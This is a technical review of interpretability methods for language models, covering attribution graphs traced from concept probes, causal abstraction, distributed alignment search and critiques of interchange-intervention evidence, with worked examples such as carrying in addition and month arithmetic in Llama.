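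Palit and colleagues made probes for four concepts, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each. The direction for each concept was the difference between the mean last-token activations of the two sets. The toxicity texts came from pairs of rude sentences and their polite rewrites, and the sentiment texts came from film reviews. For reasoning, they contrasted questions that need several facts with questions that need one, and for truthfulness they pooled three of Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

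They also had to choose a layer, and looked for the one where the average score of the positive examples rose most steeply, requiring its accuracy to be close to the peak. The layer with the highest accuracy may be a poor choice, because the residual stream can carry a concept for many layers after the model has computed it. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the chosen layer was 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

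*Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, an earlier paper, uses a simpler method to trace back from an internal target. It takes the projection onto a refusal direction at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2b-it, computes its gradient at layer 5, and ranks SAE features by how well their directions match that gradient. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model accepts, the top features include sexual content and domination. Adding one of these features to the prompt's activations made the model refuse for a reason that matched the feature, while randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal score. The ranking leaves out the activation $a_s$, so it finds features that would raise the score if they were active, whereas an attribution graph finds features that did raise it. The demonstration uses three prompts written to be borderline for refusal, which one of the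 researchers called "very cherry-picked".

### Removing features from each graph

Palit and colleagues built two graphs for each prompt, one for the probe score and one for the next word. They then removed the features that were only in the probe's graph, those only in the word's graph, or those in both. These results are for Gemma-2-2B on 50 prompts per concept, and the brackets show the percentage of prompts whose most likely next word changed.

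| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Word-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing the probe-only features cut the score by more than half and changed no output words. Removing the word-only features changed every output word and moved the score by 0.7. Palit and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a neuropsychology term for when two kinds of damage each impair a different ability and leave the other intact. They conclude that the model uses separate circuits to represent a concept and to produce output words.

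That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Palit and colleagues selected the probe-only features because they feed the probe, so removing them should lower its score. Likewise, removing the word-only features should affect the next word. It is more informative that removing about 190 toxicity features at once left the word unchanged. Even this follows partly from the selection, since a feature with a large estimated effect on the word would also have been in the word's graph. But the result was not guaranteed, because the estimates hold attention fixed and treat each effect as linear, and many small effects could have added up. The experiment is good evidence that the two graphs rank features sensibly, but weaker evidence that the model has two separate systems.

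The shared features are also evidence against separate systems. They make up between 46 and 60 per cent of the probe's graph, depending on the concept. For toxicity, removing about 166 of them lowered the score slightly more than removing the 190 probe-only features. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for most of the score, but removing the probe-only ones still changed a quarter of the words.

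Counting changes in the most likely word is also a coarse measure. The word's probability could fall from 90 to 50 per cent without being counted as a change, and toxicity might affect a later word instead of the next one. Palit and colleagues also don't report a control in which they remove the same number of randomly chosen active features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an internal feature for reflections in an image generator, includes a similar check. Suppressing two features ranked far below the main source in the graph left all 85 test images unchanged.

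Features that don't affect the output word for one prompt may still affect it for another. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features for "green" that are both active when a model is asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second has no effect. But when the model is asked for green's hexadecimal colour code, inhibiting the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue. Similarly, toxicity features that make no difference to "removed" might decide the answer if a user asked whether the quoted message was offensive.

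The results for Llama-3.2-1B are less clear. Removing the probe-only features again changed no words, but for truthfulness it also barely changed the score (by −0.001). That probe was right only 55.2 per cent of the time, and its graph had about 11 probe-only features, so there was little to remove. For sentiment, the score went from −0.47 to 2.40. This changed its sign and made its magnitude about five times as large, although Palit and colleagues describe it as a reduction in magnitude.

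### What the probes turned out to detect

The graphs are more convincing when used to find out what a probe responds to. For toxicity, two first-layer features accounted for much of the probe's response. One is active on insults about intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs, and each appeared in about half of the prompts. Palit and colleagues used paired sentences hoping to isolate the intent to harm, but a rude sentence and its polite rewrite differ mainly in the rude words. The graphs suggest that the probe relies heavily on those words, which its 90 per cent accuracy could not have shown.

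The reasoning probe has a similar problem. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no simple recall prompts, but it seems to mark a type of question rather than the process of reasoning, because it is active on comparisons such as "formal or casual".

These readings depend on the labels people give to features, and those labels can be unreliable. When discussing toxicity, Palit and colleagues describe one first-layer feature as a detector of expletives and slurs. In the sentiment analysis, the same feature is active in 87 of 100 prompts, about equally on positive and negative reviews. There they describe it as a marker of film-review style, so at least one of the two labels must be incomplete.

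### Predicting accuracy from the shape of a graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether accurate probes have recognisable graphs. For each of the four concepts, they built graphs for 100 prompts at each of about 26 layers. They computed 35 statistics for each graph, such as its density and strongest link, and averaged them over the prompts, which gave roughly 100 data points, one per combination of concept and layer. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, predicted the probe's accuracy from these averages with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.65 for ridge regression, a linear method. In layers where the probe was more accurate, influence tended to be concentrated in fewer features.

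A baseline that used only the layer scored 0.08, but much of the gap between that and 0.91 comes from differences in average accuracy between concepts. With each concept's average subtracted, the baseline scored 0.59 and gradient boosting 0.93. The test data were also close to the training data. The split kept each pair of concept and layer together, but layer 13 for toxicity could be in the training set while layer 14 was in the test set, and from the middle of the model onwards, the graphs of neighbouring layers shared about 90 per cent of their features.

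Holding out a whole concept is a harder test. Gemma's correlations were 0.93 to 0.95 on the two concepts for which Palit and colleagues give figures, but Llama's ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. Even within concepts, Llama's result was only 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero. Four concepts and two small models are too few to establish a general signature. Palit and colleagues suggest using graph shape as a "probe-free indicator" of whether a model has learned a concept, but building these graphs requires a probe direction as the target. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses the structure of ordinary output graphs in a related way, to predict whether an answer is faithful.

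It is also unclear which directions the graphs explain. Palit and colleagues write in the main text that they made the four concept directions orthogonal by removing from each one whatever it shared with those before it. In an appendix, they write that the graphs used the raw mean differences and that a covariance-adjusted direction served only to measure accuracy. If the appendix is right, the graph statistics and the accuracy describe different directions. If the main text is right, each later direction lacks whatever it shared with earlier ones, and its graph will leave out the features behind that shared part. In either case, the low similarity between the corrected directions (at most 0.069) can't show that the model itself keeps the concepts separate, because the correction was designed to produce it.

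### Errors inherited from the transcoder

Every graph of this kind describes the substitute model, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses that the graph explains the original model only if the substitute is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disturbing both models in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Removing features from the original model, as Palit and colleagues did, is a useful check on the end result, but it doesn't confirm each link in the graph.

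Error nodes are a more visible problem because they have no incoming links, so the trace stops there. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, about 39 per cent of the influence on the output started at error nodes instead of at the words of the prompt. When the researchers gave a model a harmful request in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. Tracing back from a toxicity probe might be just as difficult when slurs are disguised. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen (2025) review replications by several organisations and add that a graph traces one run and doesn't directly give a general algorithm.

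Fixed attention matters especially for the harassment report. The insult is in the middle of the sentence and the probe reads the last token, so attention heads have to carry the information forward. The graph can show that they did, but not why they attended to the insult or whether the quotation marks made any difference.

The cross-layer transcoder may also have influenced the finding that toxicity depends on first-layer features. Because a cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, training can replace a chain of steps with one early feature that produces the chain's final result directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps. Gemma's middle layers might therefore do more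 to recognise toxicity than the graphs show. Ordinary transcoders are available for the same model, so one could rebuild the toxicity graphs with them and check whether the two first-layer features still dominate.

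## How is a hypothesised algorithm matched to the inside of a network?

An attribution graph shows which features led to a result, but a researcher still has to work out what algorithm, if any, those features carry out. In causal abstraction, the researcher instead starts by writing down an algorithm that could solve the task, then looks for its variables inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

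### What counts as a match

Atticus Geiger and co-authors developed most of this approach. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) set out the experimental method, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gave a general theory.

The algorithm is written as a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from those before it. The network is also a causal model, but a much larger one whose variables are activations. An alignment between the two assigns each variable $V$ of the algorithm its own part $Z$ of the network and a map $\tau$ that translates the activations in $Z$ into values of $V$. Any remaining activations have no counterpart in the algorithm.

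The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is an abstraction of the network $\mathcal{N}$ if, for every input $x$ and every value $z$ to which one could set $Z$,

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{Z\leftarrow z}(x)\big) = \mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow \tau(z)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

For a hypothesised algorithm to match a network, two procedures must give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, let it finish running, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate first and then make the corresponding change in the algorithm. The interventions are essential because two different algorithms can agree on every ordinary input, so testing on those inputs can't distinguish them.

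Nobody can try every possible setting of the activations, so in practice researchers use interchange interventions, which only set $Z$ to values that it takes on real inputs. The value comes from the run on a source input $s$ and goes into the run on a base input $b$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{Z\leftarrow \mathcal{N}(s)}(b) = \mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow \mathcal{A}(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

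$D$ is the set of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A high IIA supports the match on the pairs in $D$, but it doesn't prove that the equation above holds in general. Abstraction also has several competing definitions, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) note in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers have not agreed on which one suits which situation.

### Swapping a carry

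The school method of adding two-digit numbers, for example, has a variable called the carry, which is 1 if the units add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The base is 36 + 47 and the source is 21 + 15.

| Step | Base, 36 + 47 | Source, 21 + 15 | Base with the source's carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the units | 13 | 6 | 13 |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| Units digit of the answer | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 |
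| Answer | 83 | 36 | 73 |

Now suppose the carry is in the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. The matching swap is an activation patch that copies the activation at that site from the run on 21 + 15 into the run on 36 + 47. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 73.

This test is demanding because 73 is not the correct answer to either sum. An answer of 83 would instead suggest that the site has no effect, and 36 would suggest that it already holds the source's whole answer. If the network answered 76, the site would probably hold the sum of the units (6 in the source), which later layers would use to work out both the carry and the units digit.

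### Learning which part to swap

The whole activation at a site usually contains more than one variable. If it holds the tens digits as well as the carry, swapping all of it will change both. Early studies tried swapping smaller groups of neurons, but *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can fail.

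The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Giving the base the source's first input should produce "true". But swapping the first neuron alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is "false", and one might conclude that the network has no variable for its first input. In fact, the hidden vector is just the input vector rotated by 20 degrees. If one rotates it back, swaps the first coordinate and rotates forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

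Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for networks where nobody knows it in advance. It only has to learn the few rotated coordinates that it will swap. These form the columns of a matrix $R$, which are perpendicular to one another and of length 1. The swap is then

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations in the base and source runs. This replaces the base's coordinates inside the subspace with the source's and leaves everything outside it alone. The full procedure is as follows:

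1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of coordinates $k$. Freeze the network's weights and start with a random $R$.
2. Pick a base and a source, such as 36 + 47 and 21 + 15, and use the algorithm to compute the answer after the swap, 73.
3. Run the network on both inputs and save the two activations.
4. Apply the swap in the base run and let the later layers finish.
5. Measure how much probability the network gives to 73, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to raise it.
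6. Repeat over many pairs, then compute the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

DAS matches several variables at one site by giving each its own subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also includes a remainder for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

Geiger and his co-authors first tested DAS on small networks that decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The hypothesised algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In the best settings, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached 0.60.

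### How this differs from a probe

A probe for the carry would be trained on activations labelled with the carry, such as 1 for 36 + 47 and 0 for 21 + 15. DAS is instead trained on the network's final answer after a swap, so a direction that encodes the carry but has no effect downstream does not reduce its loss.

In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues ran both tests on BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps changed the answer as predicted at only a few.

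DAS therefore combines concept reading with part of mechanism analysis. It looks for a variable that a person has named and tests whether later layers respond to it as the algorithm requires. Steering usually tests only for a general shift in behaviour, whereas an interchange intervention tests for a particular answer on each pair of inputs. But finding the carry's subspace doesn't identify the circuit, meaning the heads and MLPs that compute the carry and those that read it. A flexible enough search can also find spurious alignments, which the next section covers.

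### An early test on Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) first applied DAS to a general-purpose language model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They used a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace as well as the rotation. The model had to say "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85 per cent of the time.

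Suppose the base question is whether $2 lies between $3 and $8, and the source question is whether $6 lies between $1 and $4. The answer to both is "no", but only the source's price is above its lower bound. If the network has a variable for "above the lower bound", copying its value from the source to the base should change the base's answer to "yes", which copying the source's answer could not do.

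Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly.

| Hypothesised variable or variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
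| The pair of bounds | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

With only two possible answers, even a random rotation reaches an IIA of 0.60, so a score of 0.70 is just 0.10 better. The comparison clearly favours the boundary checks. It doesn't show that Alpaca checks only the lower bound, since fitting two variables at once is harder and could explain the slightly lower score.

The alignments also worked in new settings. Wu and colleagues trained one on prices between $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it on prices between $2.51 and $5.51, and the IIA stayed at about 0.95. An alignment trained on "yes" and "no" still reached 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False". This suggests the subspace holds the result of the comparison and not just a tendency to produce a certain word.

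### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller account of one computation in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, so the model might move six steps round it. It might instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

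Feucht and colleagues used DAS to look for the starting month, the offset and the resulting month at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the offset worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, the IIA dropped by about 80 points for the starting month and reached 100 per cent for the resulting month. The pattern was much the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, which suggests that this MLP combines the two inputs in all four tasks.

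The team still had to determine which of the two algorithms the model used, since both end at February. To test this, they moved the result from a question about months into an ordinary sum. Under both hypotheses, "six months after August" and "two months after December" should have the same effect on that sum. The addition hypothesis also predicts that both should produce 14, while a question with a sum of 2 should produce something different, even though its answer is also February. The model did distinguish such cases. In over 60 per cent of swaps it gave the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month.

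The swaps also helped to explain the model's mistakes. On the month questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63 per cent of swaps produced the correct sum (30 in this case), so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues then used both probes and circuit analysis. They trained probes on ordinary addition to read where a sum falls in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Steering along the probes' directions changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the steering had to be ten times the natural strength. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, that write into the subspace found by DAS. Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86 per cent.

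Probes alone would have been misleading here. They detected the circle of months at the month token, but at the last token they couldn't reliably detect it until layers 22 to 25, after the addition was done. The evidence comes from only one model, and the team did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

### What the researcher has to supply

DAS automates only the search for a subspace. The researcher has to supply the algorithm, the variable, the pairs of inputs and the site.

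The choice of pairs can greatly change the score. If all the digits are random, the base and source have the same carry about half the time. The algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a site unrelated to the carry would still score about 50 per cent. It would fail every pair in which the carry differs, provided that the network adds correctly. Both kinds of pair are necessary, because pairs with the same carry show whether a swap disturbs something else, but it is best to score the two kinds separately or give them equal weight.

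Finding the site can take a long time because DAS needs a new training run for each candidate layer and position. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) narrow the search with optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving mass from one distribution to another over the smallest total distance. They record how swapping each variable changes the algorithm's outputs over many pairs of inputs, and how swapping each site changes the network's output probabilities. Optimal transport then matches all the variables at once to the sites whose effects are most similar. Researchers can swap the matched sites directly or run DAS only on them.

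They tested this on a small recurrent network that adds 4-bit binary numbers, with the three internal carries as variables. They also tested it on Gemma-2-2B, using multiple-choice questions from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

| Method | Binary addition: IIA | Time | Multiple choice: IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS at every site | 0.991 | 55 seconds | 0.896 | 510 minutes |
| Optimal transport, then DAS | 0.991 | 15 seconds | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
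| Optimal transport alone, in two stages | 0.936 | 20 seconds | 0.861 | 68 minutes |

The last row uses principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In the run that Chang and colleagues illustrate, the method located each carry, as expected, in the network's state immediately after the network had read the bits that determine that carry. Optimal transport takes far less time than a full search, but it isn't the only method that does. On the multiple-choice task, a method that learns which principal components to swap reached 0.857 in 15 minutes.

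### When the hypothesis is only partly right

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that swaps fail with no clear pattern, or that the hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases by sorting the inputs. They link two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then look for large groups in which nearly every pair is linked. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, because any group chosen for its successful swaps will score well on the inputs used to choose it.

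Li and colleagues' simplest example is a GPT-2 model trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C". Distributed alignment search (DAS) matched the final answer to an early site with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.78. Sorting the cases showed that the match held mainly when "A and B" was false, so that the answer depended on C alone. The site apparently held only C, which would give an IIA of about 0.81 on random inputs, close to the observed score. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the whole formula.

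They also gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24 per cent of pairs had a link, but the hypothesis held well for the first three positions and the last one. On new inputs, a rule based on position picked out a group with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90 per cent, and a classifier using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features picked out a group with an IIA of 98 per cent.

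A high score within a group can also be uninformative. In a test on the languages spoken in different cities, the overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, but it was about 98 per cent when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Replacing English with English should change nothing, so even a subspace with no information about language would score highly on these pairs.

Even if no alignment scores well, the network may still use the hypothesised algorithm. Wu and colleagues point out that distributed alignment search (DAS) can miss a variable that the network represents in a highly nonlinear way. Alternatively, the network might use a different algorithm that nobody has thought to test.

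A subspace can get a perfect score even when the hypothesised variable is wrong. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00. But a further search inside that subspace showed that it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word (0.97 to 0.98). BERT had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. The same check on the network that compares pairs of objects scored about 0.5, no better than chance, so that network does seem to represent equality itself.

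## Does a successful match show that the network uses the variable?

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means that swapping part of an activation changes the network's answers as the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually want to conclude that the network also computes the variable at that site and relies on it in ordinary runs. But ordinary runs involve no swaps, and since 2023 researchers have described several ways that swaps can succeed in a network that doesn't use the variable like this.

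### Patching a direction that the network ignores

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can make an irrelevant direction look important. This can happen when a network has both a disconnected direction, along which inputs differ but which later layers ignore, and a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value on every real input. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the output. Patching along a mixture of the two does, because it takes the difference between inputs along the disconnected direction and writes some of it onto the dormant one.

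Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The input affects the output only through $h_3$, because $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is dormant. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the component along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping $h_3$ instead would also give 5.

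Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". Earlier circuit work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this information to copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing. The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of the activations to swap between inputs, to find one direction for name order in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after the layer.

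The problem is likely to arise in an MLP. This one has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer can't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along the rest. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

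| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. One direction inside the MLP also did far more than the whole MLP, which is suspicious. Patching the whole MLP sets the dormant part to its value on the source input, which is the same as its value on the base input, so the patch has no effect.

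In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers behind DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary with the input and that there is no reason for this variation to avoid directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. In their example, $h_3$ in the copying network, removing the disconnected part changes the direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the test would reject the one direction that everybody agrees is right.

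Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining vector to length 1 before they patch, which weakens this example, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their case. With rescaling, the patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5, so $h_3$ passes. The illusory diagonal also passes, because only one hidden direction can affect the network's single output. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

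The general point about geometry still holds. Makelov and colleagues note that the hidden layer of the copying network can be rotated so that the illusory and faithful directions swap places. For real models, they argue from plausibility. Their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, and they find it hard to believe that all of these MLPs hold real copies of the variable that happen to cancel out.

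The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so three components that each shift the preference by half would reliably flip the answer. That is a fair defence of their measure, but anyone who followed the usual practice and reported IIA would have dismissed this direction immediately. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the effect exists, but not that a high IIA is misleading.

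Makelov and colleagues got high scores when they changed single facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. But they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, which Wu and colleagues reasonably call overfitting. In their own experiments on name order, Wu and colleagues compared neighbouring sites. The IIA was about 11 per cent before layer 8, 48 per cent at the output of its attention heads and 69 per cent after the layer, but zero at the MLP's output. This agrees with the earlier circuit analysis and suggests that a pattern across sites is more trustworthy than scores from a single site.

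### Maps flexible enough to match anything

DAS only rotates the activation before a swap, so it in effect assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. But the definition of causal abstraction allows the alignment map, the change of coordinates in which one looks for the variable, to be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on the map, one can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it.

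The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so it never loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

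Most of these assumptions are mild. The second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

The carry example shows roughly why the result is true. The base was 36 + 47, the source was 21 + 15, and the algorithm predicted 73. Because each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can make the mixture after the swap still identify both sums. When mapping back, it can send that mixture to any activation that makes the network answer 73. The map then works as a lookup table, so the swap can give the predicted answer even if the network never computes a carry.

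Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens, using reversible neural networks as maps. On the small network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations gave much lower scores in the third layer than in the first. This difference, which looks like evidence about where the variables are, disappeared with non-linear maps. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80 per cent.

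They also tried the task with two names on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. A perfect match was possible for randomly initialised models of every size and for the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The scores of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

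One algorithm for comparing the pairs, however, which copies the first object and works out the rest later, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, apparently because the maps were too small. The perfect scores on the name task came from test sentences whose names had appeared in training. When the training and test sentences shared no names, the IIA was low.

If researchers allow only rotations, they will miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any transformation, a successful match is no evidence that the network uses the variable. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a transformation to allow. Researchers had the same argument years ago about how complex a probe should be and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust rotations more, because the scores for rotations followed the model's abilities, but they admit that they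 can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may learn part of the task.

### Activations that the model never produces

A swap can produce an activation that never occurs in an ordinary run. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues proved that, with enough swaps, this happens for nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured the activations produced by mean-difference vectors, SAE reconstructions and the version of DAS that had matched an algorithm to Alpaca, and found that all three differed from natural ones.

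Unusual activations are often harmless, because the next layer may ignore the unusual part or the network may respond in the same way to a whole region of activations. They become a problem when an intervention activates a component that is inactive on real inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network that answers A if any of three hidden units is active and B otherwise. The third unit is never active on real inputs. They then added the mean difference between A and B activations to each of the two possible B activations. Both answers changed to A, which seems to confirm that the direction encodes the class. In one of the two cases, however, the third unit alone produced the change, through a route that the network never uses on real inputs.

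An intervention can also work as expected in the tested contexts but fail in others, and no finite set of tests can rule this out. In an extended version of the same network, the same vector produced the expected answer, A, in some contexts and an unrelated answer, C, in others where C would not naturally occur.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a second objective to the training of DAS, which pulls each swapped activation towards the average of real activations with the same variable values. On the Alpaca task, a small weight on this objective brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In a synthetic task, the objective also helped the learned subspace transfer to classes absent from training. But the objective reduces harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence, and a swapped activation can be close to natural ones and still switch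 on a silent unit.

### When several algorithms match

Even a sound match may not be the only one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the result of Méloux and colleagues' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. One network can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

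Different descriptions of an algorithm can be compatible. "It adds the numbers" and "it adds the units, then the tens" can both be true of the same network. The problem arises when descriptions conflict, as with the two accounts of how Llama adds months, which Feucht and colleagues could tell apart only with an extra experiment. Non-identifiability is always relative to a set of interventions, and a well-chosen new intervention can rule out some of the candidates. It can't show that only one algorithm remains, because nobody has a list of all the possible algorithms.

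Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which differences between matches are only differences of coordinates. Suppose each variable has its own block of coordinates. Every match built on those blocks still holds if one changes the coordinates inside a block in any invertible way or reorders the blocks, as long as one keeps track of which block belongs to which variable. Any other change breaks at least one possible match.

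Their example of a harmful change uses two binary variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The new coordinates are $y_1$, which is 1 when the two variables differ, and $y_2 = x_2$. These coordinates preserve all the information, but setting $x_1$ to 0 now requires copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$ instead of setting one coordinate to a fixed value. Reading $x_1$ also requires both coordinates. The theorem is useful for comparing subspaces from different training runs, but it doesn't help to choose between rival algorithms.

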